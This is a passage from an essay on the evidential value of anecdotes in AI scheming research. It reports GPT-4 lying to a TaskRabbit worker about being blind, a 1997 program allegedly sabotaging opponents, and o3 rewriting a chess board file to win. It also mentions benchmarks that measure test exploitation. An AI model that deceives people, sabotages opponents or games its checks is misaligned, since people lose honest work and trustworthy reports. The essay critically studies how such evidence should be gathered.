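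To weaken an opponent in this way, a model has to find the opponent's code and change the part that affects how well it plays. People can disagree about whether this counts as intention, but the behaviour depends on information about the opponent's software. As far as we know, the 1997 network had no such information, so its wins are very weak evidence about whether an AI system would deliberately sabotage an opponent.

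### What an anecdote can show

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of anecdotes in research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

The ape researchers often relied on impressive examples. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase made from two known words. But nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance among all the other signs. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had prompted the right signs without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed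 after he published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same problem in a well-known story about GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. Retellings of the memory bomb similarly leave out the student's encoding.

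One defence of anecdotes is that safety researchers care about the worst case, and a single example can reveal it. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can highlight risks, but argue that we need to know whether the behaviour repeats. If a tennis player calls an opponent's good serve out, we have to watch more calls to tell whether the player is a cheat or made one mistake.

Researchers who run such experiments have answered part of this criticism. They accept that measuring a tendency requires control conditions and counts, but point out that some tests are meant to find exceptions to a claim such as "this model always follows its instructions". One clear exception, however rare, refutes such a claim.

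The memory bomb could be a counterexample to the claim that a program selected for winning must learn to play well. But a counterexample has to be real, and a transcript or saved files would make that much easier to check than a paragraph written 20 years later. Someone who doubts the 1997 story can still accept the general point because of better-documented cases, such as Feldt's aircraft. Krakovna's argument is based on the length of her list, so it doesn't depend on the memory bomb or any other single entry.

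The story doesn't show how often such things happen. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did roughly what the researcher expected, so there is nothing to compare the 90 submissions with. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless write that the diversity of the anecdotes highlights "how common and widespread such surprising results are". The variety supports "widespread", since it shows that surprises occur in many kinds of experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that they are common.

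Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites several benchmarks for doing this with language models, including EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench. ImpossibleBench measures how prone models are to exploiting the tests that check their work.

A 2025 study of language models playing chess against the program Stockfish shows the advantage of publishing methods and counts. According to Summerfield and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the stored board in 74% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, but the study also counted as hacks some unexpected moves that could have been just bad moves. By that standard, a far-off move could count as a hack even if the opponent handled it without trouble.
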